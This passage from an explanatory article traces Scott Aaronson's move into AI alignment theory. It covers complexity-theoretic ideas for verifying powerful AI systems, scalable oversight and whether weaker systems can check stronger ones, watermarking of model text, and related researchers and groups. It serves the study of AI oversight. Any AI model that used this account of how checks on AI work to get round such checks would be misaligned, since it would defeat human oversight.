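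He gave two main reasons for changing his mind. The more important was that systems such as GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 were far better than he had expected, and that researchers could now test their ideas on them. The other was that Christiano and others had begun a mathematical theory that he could imagine extending. In a 2023 talk, *Reform AI Alignment*, he similarly said that a science needs either data or a clear mathematical theory, and that alignment had until recently had neither. He also admitted that he had waited until the subject was respectable.

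Christiano was Aaronson's student at MIT and studied quantum computing before turning to AI safety. Aaronson credits him with doing much to bring ideas from complexity theory into the field. When Aaronson met other safety researchers, he found them more enthusiastic than he was about using results such as IP = PSPACE to verify a powerful AI system. He thought this might work "on some level" but would need more research.

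Aaronson considered how to learn in a dangerous environment, where a single wrong action may be fatal. In a comment on his post, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy noted that even approximating the best long-run behaviour is NP-hard in such environments, although a fast method exists for safe ones. Aaronson also considered how far weaker systems can verify stronger ones. He observed that in machine learning, recognising a good picture of a cat is easier than making one, but not exponentially easier, whereas theorists believe that checking a solution to an NP-complete problem is exponentially easier than finding one. Scalable oversight depends on checking being easier than producing, and for trained networks that gap may be much smaller than the comparison with P and NP suggests.

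At OpenAI he also worked on watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in a model's text so that others can recognise it as machine-written. Filan (2023) interviewed him about this work. Aaronson writes in *Theory and AI Alignment* that he then received a three-year grant to build a group at the University of Texas at Austin that applies theoretical computer science to alignment. The grant supported Jiawei Li, one of the three who repaired the prover–estimator theorem. Xun, another of the three, is a doctoral student in the same department and now works mainly on supervising capable AI systems. Mario Szegedy, who in the 1990s helped prove a central theorem about checking proofs, co-wrote *Debate is efficient with your time*.

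Irving left the UK AI Security Institute in 2026 and co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that aims to recruit more theorists and argues that no large organisation is devoted to alignment theory. He told 80,000 Hours that the AI companies do hardly any work of this kind. He expects AI to speed up theory more than experiments, because a computer can check proofs.
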